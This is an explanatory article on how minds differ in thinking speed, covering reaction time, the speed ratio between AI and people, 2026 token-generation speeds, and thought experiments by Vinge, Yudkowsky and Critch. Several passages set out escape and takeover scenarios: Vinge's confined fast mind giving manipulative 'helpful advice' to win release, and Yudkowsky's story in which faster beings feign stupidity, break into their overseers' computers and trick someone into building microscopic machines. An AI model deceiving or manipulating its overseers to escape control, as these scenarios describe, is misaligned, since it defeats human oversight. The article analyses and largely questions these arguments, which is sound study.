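# Differences in Thinking Speed Between Intelligences, and What Reaction Time Is Worth

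## Speed of thought, reaction time and lead time

Minds differ in how quickly they think and respond. The differences are modest among people, larger between species, and could become very large between people and machines, since a computer program might one day do the same thinking as a person in a hundredth or a ten-thousandth of the time. Computer scientists, philosophers and students of strategy have asked how much advantage a faster intelligence would have over a slower rival, and whether the slower one could make up for it with earlier warning.

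Damselflies, slender relatives of dragonflies, attack resting fruit flies by hovering level with them, then darting forward to seize them with their legs. A fly can escape with a slow, stable takeoff or a faster one that depends on a single pair of thick nerve cells, the giant fibres. The faster takeoff gets the fly from its first wing movement into the air in under 7 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). Chai, Morrow and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter-duration escapes driven by Drosophila giant interneurons promote survival during predation*, silenced the giant fibres in some flies and shut 100 of these in a chamber with 100 ordinary flies and ten wild damselflies for eight hours at a time. The damselflies ate more of the silenced flies. In filmed attacks, silenced flies escaped about half as often as ordinary flies, though that comparison is based on only 31 attacks.

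When Chai and colleagues showed single flies a dark shape growing on a screen, they found no significant difference in when the ordinary flies and the other kind began to move. Against the faster-growing shape, the ordinary flies left the ground earlier because their take-off took less time. Even in an escape that lasts a fraction of a second, "faster" can refer to either the reaction or the movement that follows.

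### Four meanings of "faster"

Latency is the delay between observing something and acting on it, and reaction time is the latency of a single response. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports an average reaction time of 231 milliseconds for 1,469 adults in New Zealand who pressed a button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Other large studies have reported averages from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds, partly because monitors and mice add delays. Woods and colleagues timed finger taps separately and estimated that people needed about 131 milliseconds to detect the target and the remaining 100 to move the finger. Reaction time rose by roughly half a millisecond per year of age, mainly because older people moved the finger more slowly.

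Latency begins with the senses, and human senses are far from the fastest. Flies, bees and dragonflies can follow a light that flickers up to 240 times a second, the highest rate among animals according to the review *Temporal vision*. *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (Healy, McNally and colleagues, 2013) links small bodies and high metabolic rates to the ability to see change over shorter intervals.

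Serial speed is how quickly a mind completes steps that must follow one another, as in a proof where each line depends on the one before. Throughput is the total amount of thinking done per unit of time, including by copies working in parallel. Quality of thought is how good the conclusions are when time is not limited. People often mistake quality for speed because a better thinker may need fewer steps and so finish first.

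Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading-group guide to a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates these distinctions with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. (Latency would be the wait before the baker starts on an order.) Grace also considers searching the internet for a fact. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one would.

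A competitor can lead on one of these measures and trail on another. Grace gives the example of a shoplifter taking chewing gum from a Target store. The company has far more throughput than the thief and, given time, can probably reach better conclusions about theft, but it cannot hold a meeting before the thief reaches the door. It can station an employee there, who reacts no faster than any other person but whose procedures and incentives were worked out months or years earlier. This kind of preparation lets a slow thinker respond quickly to situations it foresaw.

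### Three forms of superintelligence

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used the idea of a mind superior only in speed to argue that nobody could safely confine a machine more intelligent than people. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to bring about release. If the prisoner spent five years planning, less than three minutes would pass for the masters.

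Vinge called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and did not think it was the important kind. "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. Presumably it would not. The example does show that speed cannot supply an ability that is entirely missing, but it is weaker evidence about a fast human mind, which can already write things down, correct its mistakes and invent better methods. A thousand years of its work might therefore accumulate in a way that the dog's experience would not.

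Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and most later writers have followed it. In Grace's summary, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. Bostrom means faster by several orders of magnitude, and the simplest case is a whole brain emulation (a working software copy of a particular brain) on fast hardware. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, organised so that together they far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, in roughly the way that people outdo chimpanzees.

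The speed form corresponds to serial speed, the collective form to throughput and the quality form to quality of thought. No form corresponds to latency. A faster mind will usually have lower latency, but as the button-pressing shows, much of any response time may be spent on something other than thinking.

Speed suits long chains of dependent steps, while numbers suit work that divides into independent pieces. Grace suggests that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective could do, at least as well. The collective has to split the task and communicate between the parts, and it cannot finish any single part as quickly. To the objection that groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, Grace replies that one fast mind could try varied approaches one after another. This seems right for pure thought, but it is less clear for work that requires being in many places at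 once, where ten slow observers see things that one fast observer misses.

It is unclear how much more a collective achieves as it grows. Phil Goetz, a participant in the discussion under Grace's guide, reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed how science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. Nobody in the exchange had data that could separate the two explanations, and the count depends on which list of significant advances one trusts. On either explanation, major advances did not increase in proportion to the thousandfold growth in the number of researchers.

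Bostrom adds that any of the three forms could in time develop the technology to build the other two, so a mind whose only advantage at first is speed could later gain the others.

### The speed ratio

The speed ratio, k, is how many times faster one mind is than another at doing the same thinking equally well. If a person needs 50 hours for an analysis and a machine produces one just as good in half an hour, k is 100 for that task. If the machine's analysis is worse, k can't be calculated until someone finds out how long a person would take to produce one of the same lower quality. The ratio can also differ from task to task, as it does for present AI systems.

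A mind's subjective time is how long a person would need to do the same thinking. For a mind that works without pause, it equals k multiplied by clock time. At k = 100, such a mind does 100 days of thinking in a day, and at k = 10,000 it does about 14 months of thinking in an hour. *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances* reports a median reaction time of 250 milliseconds for healthy volunteers responding to a visual signal. The first row of the table below converts that figure to subjective time, which is about 42 minutes at k = 10,000.

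| Time on the clock | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 milliseconds | 2.5 seconds | 25 seconds | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 4.2 days | 14 months | 114 years |
| 1 day | 10 days | 100 days | 27 years | 2,700 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |

Bostrom's own illustrations mostly agree with this arithmetic. In a passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation at k = 10,000 reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and one at k = 1,000,000 does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day (eight hours comes to about 900 years). In the same passage, a friend drops a teacup and the emulation at k = 10,000 watches it fall for several hours. That is too long, because a cup falls from table height in about 0.4 seconds,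 which is a little over an hour for the emulation.

Adding copies does not raise k. A hundred people working for a day do a hundred days of thinking in total, but none of them gets more than one day along any chain of dependent steps. Speed and number are easy to confuse when a writer describes an AI system that is fast, numerous and clever. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, deliberately combines all three in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He imagines a country of 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate, and supposes that because AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, this country takes ten cognitive actions for every one taken by anyone else. If such a country prevailed over its rivals, it would be hard to tell how much of the victory was due to speed.

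One way to explain the drop from "hundreds" to "ten" is to suppose that a tenth of the time an action takes is spent on something other than thinking. Faster thinking could then make the action at most ten times quicker.

### Windows, warnings and leads

Three further quantities are measured in calendar time and are not properties of any mind. The reaction window is the period in which a response still changes the outcome. Warning time is the time between learning that something is coming and its arrival. A lead is the time by which one competitor is ahead of the next.

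Suppose a flood will reach a town in four hours, and the town can be saved by opening the right sluice gates at least an hour before the water arrives. The warning time is four hours and the reaction window is three. A person takes ten hours to work out which gates to open and two hours to open them. A human engineer therefore needs twelve hours and fails. An engineer at k = 10 needs one hour to think and two for the gates, and finishes just in time. An engineer at k = 10,000 needs only about four seconds to think but still needs two hours for the gates.

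If a response requires H hours of human thought and a hours of everything else, a mind with speed ratio k completes it in H/k + a hours. It succeeds if that is no longer than the window W. No speed of thought is enough if W is shorter than a, and an ordinary person can respond in time if W is longer than H + a. Thinking speed changes the result only when W is between a and H + a, and even then a mind gains nothing from being faster than the window requires.

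Flies attacked by damselflies show a similar pattern, although the two kinds of fly differed in a, the duration of the movement, and not in the speed of any thinking. In the attacks that Chai and colleagues filmed, ordinary flies always escaped when the damselfly's top speed stayed below about 17 centimetres per second, but silenced flies often did not. Faster attacks caught some ordinary flies too. An opponent, unlike a flood, can shorten the window, and in these faster attacks the damselfly accelerated as it closed in, reaching its top speed about 30 milliseconds before contact.

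A faster mind can do more thinking in the same period of warning. Thirty days' notice gives a person thirty days of thought, but it gives a mind at k = 100 more than eight years. The same is true of the time a rival has to close a lead. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, a lead of 49 months. If the Soviet physicists had thought at k = 100, they would have had about 400 years of subjective time in which to catch up. This would have shortened the lead only to the extent that thinking, rather than plutonium production, had delayed them. If both sides had thought at k = 100, each would have had the same 400 years, so neither would have gained on the other by thinking faster.

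The largest claim for speed is that it could bring a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve complete world domination. Whether it could depends partly on when a difference in speed changes who wins an ordinary contest. It also depends on whether a mind could win through speed alone if it began with no advantage over its opponent in judgement, numbers or resources.

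## How fast machines think compared with people

Predictions that machines will think thousands or millions of times faster than people usually start from hardware speeds. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts a neuron's peak firing rate at about 200 times a second. A modern processor's clock ticks about two billion times a second, ten million times as often. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than about 120 metres a second, while computers can send signals as light, which is about 2.5 million times faster.

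These figures describe components, whereas the speed of a mind depends on how long it takes to complete a useful step and how many steps it needs. By that measure, the language models of 2026 are far less than a million times as fast as people, and on some tasks they are slower.

### From clock ticks to tokens

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, published in early 2024, the researcher Ege Erdil called the comparison between neurons and processor clocks misleading. His example was the A100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind that runs most language models. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, but fetching data from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching it from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Because of memory delays and the time needed to start each operation, even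 the smallest multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), or more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to keep most of the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. For each token, the data pass through about 100 layers, and each layer requires at least two sequential multiplications. Two hundred multiplications of 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds. The model can't start a token until it has the previous one, so it writes a single reply at about 50 tokens a second. The chip can work on many other requests during the same 20 milliseconds, which raises throughput but doesn't speed up any single reply.

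Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He added that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second, enough to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But that is a measure of throughput. If a neuron needs 5 milliseconds to fire, a chain of 200 neurons takes a second, so a brain could not work through the model's layers nearly that fast.

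The objection to clock speeds still holds, but 50 tokens a second was the speed of GPUs run economically in 2024, not a physical limit. An operator could get more speed by splitting the matrices into small pieces across many chips and leaving most of each chip idle. If every multiplication then took the minimum 4.5 microseconds, and passing results between chips took no time, the model would produce about 1,100 tokens a second.

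### Token speeds in 2026

Companies reached speeds of this order in 2026, using a different kind of chip. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) announced a model for writing software that generates more than 1,000 tokens a second. It is a smaller version of another model and does less work per token, so its speed did not show whether a leading model could run as fast. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, at up to 750 tokens a second. According to Cerebras (2026), whose chips run the service, the fast version has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), precision and reasoning settings as the standard one.

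OpenAI says Ultrafast runs at up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies about 54 tokens a second for the standard service. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, May 2026) reported about 40 tokens a second for the standard version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The ordinary speed of a leading model had therefore hardly changed in the two years since Erdil's post, though the models had become much better and customers could now pay for faster replies.

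Newer models have fast versions too. GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November, generates tokens up to 4.5 times as fast in Ultrafast mode as at standard speed, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. Anthropic's documentation page *Fast mode* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at up to 2.5 times standard speed.

The chips are also improving. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* reports that the CS-4, introduced in August, runs gpt-oss-120b, a mid-sized open model, at more than 4,400 tokens a second. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, attribute the doubling in speed over the previous system to more power and a higher clock frequency, so clock speed matters once engineers have removed enough of the other delays. Cerebras extrapolates from its own tests to more than 1,000 tokens a second on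 models with over ten trillion weights. Its *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) sets a 2027 target of 5,000 tokens a second on the largest models.

The highest speed so far comes from a chip that can run only one model. *The path to ubiquitous AI* (Bajic) describes how the company Taalas built the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, into the chip's circuits. The chip generates 17,000 tokens a second for each user. Taalas stored the weights at very low precision to fit the model on the chip, which made the answers somewhat worse.

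### What limits the speed of a single reply

A model has to read its weights from memory for every token it writes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how long this takes for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The weights occupy 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading them once takes about 0.87 milliseconds, and faster arithmetic would not reduce that time. This alone limits a reply to about 1,150 tokens a second.

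Real systems fall well short of this. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 runs of a closely related model and found that the memory achieved about 30 per cent of its rated speed. Communication, scheduling and other overheads added about 5 milliseconds per token. Reading the memory and these overheads together take almost 8 milliseconds per token, which gives about 125 tokens a second. The time per token grows with the length of the conversation, because for each new token the model also reads stored results for all the earlier ones.

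Operators can recover some of the loss through speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the predictions in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a pass. Epoch AI estimates that the best versions triple the rate of output for a fixed number of users.

Adding chips provides more memory bandwidth (data delivered per second), but the chips have to exchange results after every layer. According to Cerebras, adding hardware beyond a certain point makes the model slower. To address this, the company makes a single chip from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of very fast memory beside 900,000 small processors. This memory delivers 21 petabytes a second, about 36 times as much as the Nvidia rack in Epoch AI's example.

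The wafer's weakness is its small memory. The third generation of the chip holds only 44 gigabytes, whereas one current Nvidia package can hold 288. The weights of Kimi K2.6 alone would fill 12 wafers. A large model therefore has to run on a chain of wafers, and every handover between them adds delay. Xie and colleagues also point out that this kind of memory has almost stopped shrinking, so the third generation holds little more than the second, which held 40 gigabytes. They estimate that 24 of the wafer systems, enough for the open model DeepSeek V4, cost as much as five Nvidia racks, which could serve far more people at a lower speed.

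Serving each user faster generally reduces a system's total throughput. A rack can read the weights once and then compute the next token for hundreds of users, so serving only a few wastes most of its capacity. Xie and colleagues compare the choice between throughput and speed to that between a bus and a Ferrari. Willison (2026), in *7th February 2026*, noted that Anthropic was charging $150 per million output tokens for the fast version of Opus 4.6 and $25 for the normal one, or six times the price for 2.5 times the speed. By May, the fast version had slowed to about 1.75 times the normal speed.

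Xie and colleagues nevertheless spent 80 per cent of their April AI budget on it. When Anthropic released the more capable Opus 4.7 without a fast version, many engineers at Xie's firm refused to switch, choosing faster thinking over better thinking, though this is one firm's experience.

### From tokens to finished work

People speak at about 150 words a minute, or roughly three tokens a second. The table compares that with the machine speeds above.

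| Model and service | Tokens a second | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard (implied) | 54 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | up to 250 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | over 330 |
| gpt-oss-120b on CS-4 | over 4,400 | about 1,500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip | 17,000 | about 5,700 |

Speech expresses only part of a person's thinking, so the last column doesn't measure the speed ratio k. Much of a model's output is hidden too, because current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

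Suppose a person thinks about a technical question for five minutes and then gives a 300-token answer in 100 seconds, taking 400 seconds in all. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast could write an answer of that length in 0.4 seconds, 250 times faster than the person speaks. If it first spends 20 seconds writing 15,000 tokens of reasoning and another 20 seconds waiting for searches and programs to run, it finishes in about 40 seconds, and k is 10. If the first attempt fails and the model has to start again, k is 5. At the standard speed, the first attempt takes about five minutes, only slightly less than the person needs, and with one failure the person finishes first.

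Measurements show the same effect on a smaller scale. Cerebras timed GPT-5.6 Sol at both speeds, and the fast version was 5.6 times faster on legal, financial and engineering tasks and 6.9 times faster on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems. If the model was writing 14 times faster throughout, about 12 per cent of the original time on the professional tasks, and 8 per cent on the exam questions, was spent on things that faster writing does not speed up. OpenAI counts three such things when it estimates how long a task takes: processing the input, running tools and sending data over the network.

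Finished work is therefore a better basis for comparison. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated about 535,000 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. A programmer who translated 500 lines each working day would need more than four years, and one who translated 2,000 would need more than a year. On those assumptions, Claude and the engineer finished between 35 and 140 times faster.

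This is still not a clean measurement of k. Copies of a model can convert different files at the same time, so the 11 days reflect throughput as well as serial speed. The task also suits a machine unusually well, because the old program provides an exact standard for testing the new one. The ratio would probably be lower for work without such a standard, which needs more human judgement.

The ratio varies even more between kinds of task. In the discussion under his post, Erdil estimated that computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people, while the language models of the time wrote only about 20 times faster than a person types. He also said that in 1997 chess programs on ordinary computers were slower than the best human players and could match them only with orders of magnitude more time to think. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play at Garry Kasparov's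 level under the normal time limits.

### Reflexes and week-long tasks

In a study by Woods and colleagues, adults pressed a button an average of 231 milliseconds after a target appeared. Vercel, a company that relays requests to AI models, publishes live measurements on its page *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*, which shows a median wait of 1.1 seconds before the first token. That is more than 800 milliseconds longer than the people took, so k is about 0.2 for this task.

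During that first second, the request crosses the network and may wait in a queue, and the model processes the entire prompt. Generating output faster does not shorten this delay. Anthropic states that its fast mode improves output speed, not the time to the first token.

The delay before a model starts writing hardly matters in a long task. GPT-6 Astra's fast version writes about 84 tokens a second once it has started, so 100,000 tokens take about 20 minutes, and one more second adds little. An agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools, may go through the delay hundreds of times, but even 500 requests would add only about nine minutes.

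A person works perhaps 40 of the 168 hours in a week. A machine that thought at the same speed but never stopped would finish a 40-hour task in less than two days. A model that is slower than a person to press a button can therefore still finish a report days earlier.

Large models that people reach over a network have slow reflexes, but smaller programs built for quick responses react much faster than people, as in some video games.

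### How fast could machines become?

In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the essayist Gwern Branwen starts from a demonstration in which a language model on a Cerebras system completed a programming task in 1,500 milliseconds, and suggests that engineers might cut this to about 10 milliseconds. At that speed, k would be 360,000 if a person needed an hour to write the same program.

Gwern lists ten ways to save time. Some change the hardware, such as higher clock speeds with more powerful cooling, or circuits that use light. Others change the task or the model, such as a programming language that expresses a whole program in a few tokens, shorter chains of reasoning, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one.

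The estimate assumes that these savings multiply and that the program at the end is still good enough. The second assumption is weaker because several of the savings reduce quality. The Taalas chip, which follows one of Gwern's suggestions by building the weights into the circuits, gains speed but loses some quality. Gwern proposes to recover the quality by running ten fast copies and selecting the best answer, which works only where something can recognise the best answer quickly. Gwern also doubts that anyone would need complicated programs within milliseconds.

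In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the speeds of transistors and neurons. They assume that a transistor switches at least a billion times a second and that the fastest neurons fire 100 times a second. Even with a generous allowance of 1,000 switches in a row to reproduce the effect of one firing, the hardware could get through a million firings in sequence each second, 10,000 times the brain's rate.

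This calculation does not predict the speed of any particular machine. It assumes that engineers know how to express human thinking in circuits, and that these circuits never wait for data from a distant memory. It also leaves out deciding whether a neuron should fire, although Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that required well over 1,000 further switches in a row. Erdil's objection applies to the whole calculation, since memory and communication slowed his GPU far more than its transistors did.

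An engineer who works on AI chips responded to Erdil by proposing a design that removes the wait for memory by giving every connection in the network its own circuit. The engineer estimated that this design would run one to two million times faster than the brain. For a model with 175 billion weights, it would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100, a leading GPU of the time.

Erdil replied that a version with 10<sup>15</sup> connections, laid flat, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes more than three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a machine that size could take at most about 300,000 steps a second if all its parts were synchronized. The engineer had assumed that the brain takes about 1,000 steps a second, so the machine would be at most about 300 times faster, rather than a million times.

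The engineer answered that the parts need not be synchronized. Each group of chips would handle one layer and pass its results to the next, so a signal would seldom have to cross the whole machine. That would shorten each step, but a thought that runs through every layer would still have to travel the full route. Nobody has built such a machine, so estimates of its top speed depend on how closely engineers think they can pack the circuits.

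## Thought experiments about much faster and much slower minds

Nobody has built a mind that thinks thousands of times faster than a person at everything, so claims about what such a mind could do rest largely on thought experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches the dangers of AI, imagined humans as the fast minds, dealing with slow and rather dim aliens. Andrew Critch, who also works on those dangers, asks people to picture themselves as plants. Vernor Vinge wondered what a dog could achieve with a thousand years of thought.

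### A message from slower beings

In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the average person on Earth has an IQ of 140, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, instead of one in a million. One night the stars begin to flicker so that every 1,005 milliseconds, as seen from Earth, a star becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People read the changes as ones and zeros. After about seven weeks they have 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, and the flickering stops for ten years.

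The bits form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 bits in each cell. After years of study, two theories remain. The grid is either a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change in steps according to fixed rules. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 bits fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and look nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. A third grid, ten years later, shows how the objects accelerate, and physicists have to revise their equations. The fifth, sixth and seventh grids look as expected.

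People conclude that our universe is a simulation and that its makers are trying to talk to them. Thousands of years later, they work out that tentacled creatures in the pictures are teaching them to say "rock". Another million years pass before the aliens explain how to reply. Humanity pretends to be stupid, persuades the aliens to let it onto their internet, breaks into their computers and tricks someone into mixing vials that produce microscopic machines. By then, half a billion years have passed for humanity since the aliens began to speak, and three days have passed for the aliens.

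If an alien day is about as long as ours, these figures imply a speed ratio of roughly 60 billion. Even the chip engineer who answered Erdil hoped for only one or two million. Yudkowsky's humans also number seven billion, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein, which makes seven million. He says the aliens would not be very intelligent even at equal speed. Because the humans are more numerous and cleverer as well as faster, their victory doesn't show what speed alone would have achieved.

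Yudkowsky claims that a fast mind has a long time to think between observations. If we grant the speed ratio, this follows from arithmetic. A video camera that takes 30 frames a second gives a mind running at 10,000 times human speed about five and a half subjective minutes between frames, and a mind running at 1,000,000 times human speed about nine hours.

The other claim is that a good enough mind can infer a great deal from very little data. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a serious hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He adds that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

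### What three frames can settle

Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of data can, on average, eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Picking out one theory from a billion equally likely ones therefore takes about 30 yes-or-no observations, because 2<sup>30</sup> is just over a billion. An observer who eliminates only a quarter of the remaining theories each time needs 73. Better reasoning cuts the data needed by more than half in this example, but no amount of extra thinking time can reduce the number of observations below 30.

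He argues that people work nowhere near the limit. His standard is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that would need infinite computing power. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2<sup>−L</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. Any program that contradicts the data is discarded. Defenders of the claim about the apple add that a program for general relativity might fit into a kilobyte, about 8,000 bits, while a few images contain millions of bits.

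Those millions of bits help only if they are relevant to the question. When two theories predict the same images, seeing those images doesn't change how probable one theory is relative to the other. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a falling apple differ by at most about one part in a billion, and one pixel of a webcam may cover a millimetre, which is far too coarse to show the difference.

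The computational physicist who writes as titotal gave the fullest version of this objection in 2023, and it applies to Newton's theory as well. Suppose the camera films two 100-gram apples falling half a metre apart. Under Newton's theory they attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on each apple several billion times as hard. The film shows two objects dropping at the same rate and getting no closer together. For an observer who has never heard of the Earth, that is evidence against a theory in which all masses attract. To keep the theory, the observer has to suppose that something 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple is outside the picture. It is simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship.

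In the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between ordinary objects, using a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal remarks that nobody runs an experiment like that by accident. But with the right kind of observations, even modest machines can find deep regularities. Freethink's *A neural network discovered Copernicus’ heliocentricity on its own* describes a network that inferred from measurements of the movements of the Sun and Mars that the planets go round the Sun.

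titotal also played a trick on the reader. The post opens with a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invites readers to work out how a superintelligence might get from these to general relativity. Both pictures came from computer graphics software that contained no theory of gravity from either Newton or Einstein.

Defenders reply that Yudkowsky said only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses under consideration, which is a much weaker claim than that the observer would believe it. This is fair, but the weaker claim is less interesting, because having a theory on a list is of little use without some way to pick it out. A mind that listed simple mathematical theories would reach general relativity before it saw an apple, and titotal points out that a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equations.

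The other reply is that an image contains far more than the apple's fall. Shadows, reflections and the way a lens separates colours all carry information about light, and studying light led physicists to relativity. titotal answers that each of these also depends on unknown quantities. For example, the colours that a hot object gives off depend on its temperature, which the observer doesn't know. The reply also weakens the argument about the kilobyte, because a program that reproduces the image must describe the camera, the apple and the room as well as the laws of physics, and that description is likely to be much longer than the laws.

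On the strong reading, in which the observer comes to rely on the theory, titotal has the better argument. But titotal also makes important concessions in the same post. Two frames in which an apple turns slightly could reveal that the world has three dimensions. An AI with the same experiments as human physicists could find the laws of physics far faster than they did, and no real AI would be limited to three frames.

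Physicists already face a problem of this kind. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that they have several frameworks for quantum gravity, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experimental evidence that favours one over the others. More thought could produce another framework without showing which one is right. In mathematics, by contrast, a valid proof settles a question without new observations.

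The plot of Yudkowsky's own story fits the objection well. After ten years of work, a planet of brilliant people still had two theories, and about two minutes of starlight then let them rule one out. Thinking could not replace those 128 bits of data, but without the ten years of work nobody would have had a theory for them to confirm.

A few people have tried to decode simulated alien messages. In 2022, a member of the online forum LessWrong posted a file of 2,095 numbers as a pretend alien message and gave readers two weeks to find the short program that produced it. They found it in two days. *Challenge*, a follow-up by another member, attributes this to a familiar number format and to the simple way in which each number depended on earlier ones. It presented a new file, produced by a program of similar length without those features, which its author expected nobody to solve. Spektrum der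 Wissenschaft's *Father and daughter decipher artificial "alien code"* (2024) describes how Ken and Keli Chaffin spent more than a year on a message composed for an art and science project called A Sign in Space. In a solution that the SETI League describes, apparently to the same message, blocks of 1, 6, 7 and 8 pixels stand for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. The solvers recognised these because they had learned the same chemistry as the designers.

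The solvers of these puzzles already had everything they needed, either in the file or in their heads, except time to search. A mind at k = 100 might have done the Chaffins' year of work in under four days. But if half of the message had been missing, it would have had no advantage over them.

### People as slow as plants

Critch spent about twelve years explaining to people why AI might endanger humanity. Listeners would ask for a story of how things could go wrong, think of a way to escape that particular story, and relax. He now starts more generally, by telling them that transistors can fire about ten million times faster than brain cells. He then shows a slow-motion film, shot from a train pulling into a station, in which the people on the platform hardly move. Finally, he asks listeners to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world decide and act ten million times faster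 than people. To those systems, the year would be like ten million years spent among nearly motionless objects that they could take apart for fuel or carbon.

He says he has tried this on about 30 people and showed half of them the film. All of them seemed more thoughtful after hearing that people would be to AI as plants are to people. Those who saw the film seemed to spend considerably longer thinking up their own ways for things to go wrong. These are his own impressions of conversations he led, and they concern how persuasive the comparison is, not how accurate it is.

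The film slows motion about 26 times, according to one viewer's calculation from the frame rates, far less than the ratio of ten million he has in mind. At that ratio, a second would last 116 days, and someone walking briskly would advance about 12 millimetres a day, which is roughly how fast a plant grows. But the ten million comes from comparing components, so Erdil's objection to clock speeds fully applies to it. At k = 100, the same walker would cover 1.4 centimetres a second, which is closer to a snail's pace than to a plant's growth.

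Critch also imagines the machines *acting* ten million times faster, but faster thinking doesn't by itself speed up factories, vehicles or experiments.

The main weakness of comparing people to plants is that people can prepare for a danger before it arrives, whereas a tree can't learn that a forester is coming next month. People can set traps, build machines that react faster than they do, and agree in advance on what should happen when there is no time for discussion. An electrician needs a quarter of a second to react, but can protect a house with a circuit breaker that cuts the current in a few hundredths of a second. A Venus flytrap closes in about a tenth of a second, but natural selection took millions of years to produce it, and the plant can't design another trap for a new kind of prey. People also build the AI systems in question and control their electricity supply, while plants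 never had comparable control over people.

People cleared forests because they had axes, fire and a use for farmland. Speed is not the main reason they dominate plants, since squirrels and locusts are also enormously faster than trees and don't dominate forests. In Critch's comparison, as in Yudkowsky's story, the faster side is also much cleverer.

People who defend the comparison reply that the fast side needn't treat people as scenery, because it can talk to them. Speakers in a conversation leave about a fifth of a second between turns. A mind at k = 10,000 could use that gap to consider its answer for 33 minutes, look things up and rehearse several versions. This is a real advantage, but it depends on people being unlike plants, which can't be persuaded. Conversation is also a slow way to learn about someone. A ten-minute chat would last 69 days for the faster mind, and the other person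 would reveal no more than in any other ten-minute chat.

Critch's picture illustrates how anyone who waits to see what a much faster opponent does before thinking about a response may be too late. Defenses have to be in place beforehand, like a circuit breaker, but they protect only against the kinds of threat that somebody foresaw, and an opponent with years of subjective time can look for other kinds.

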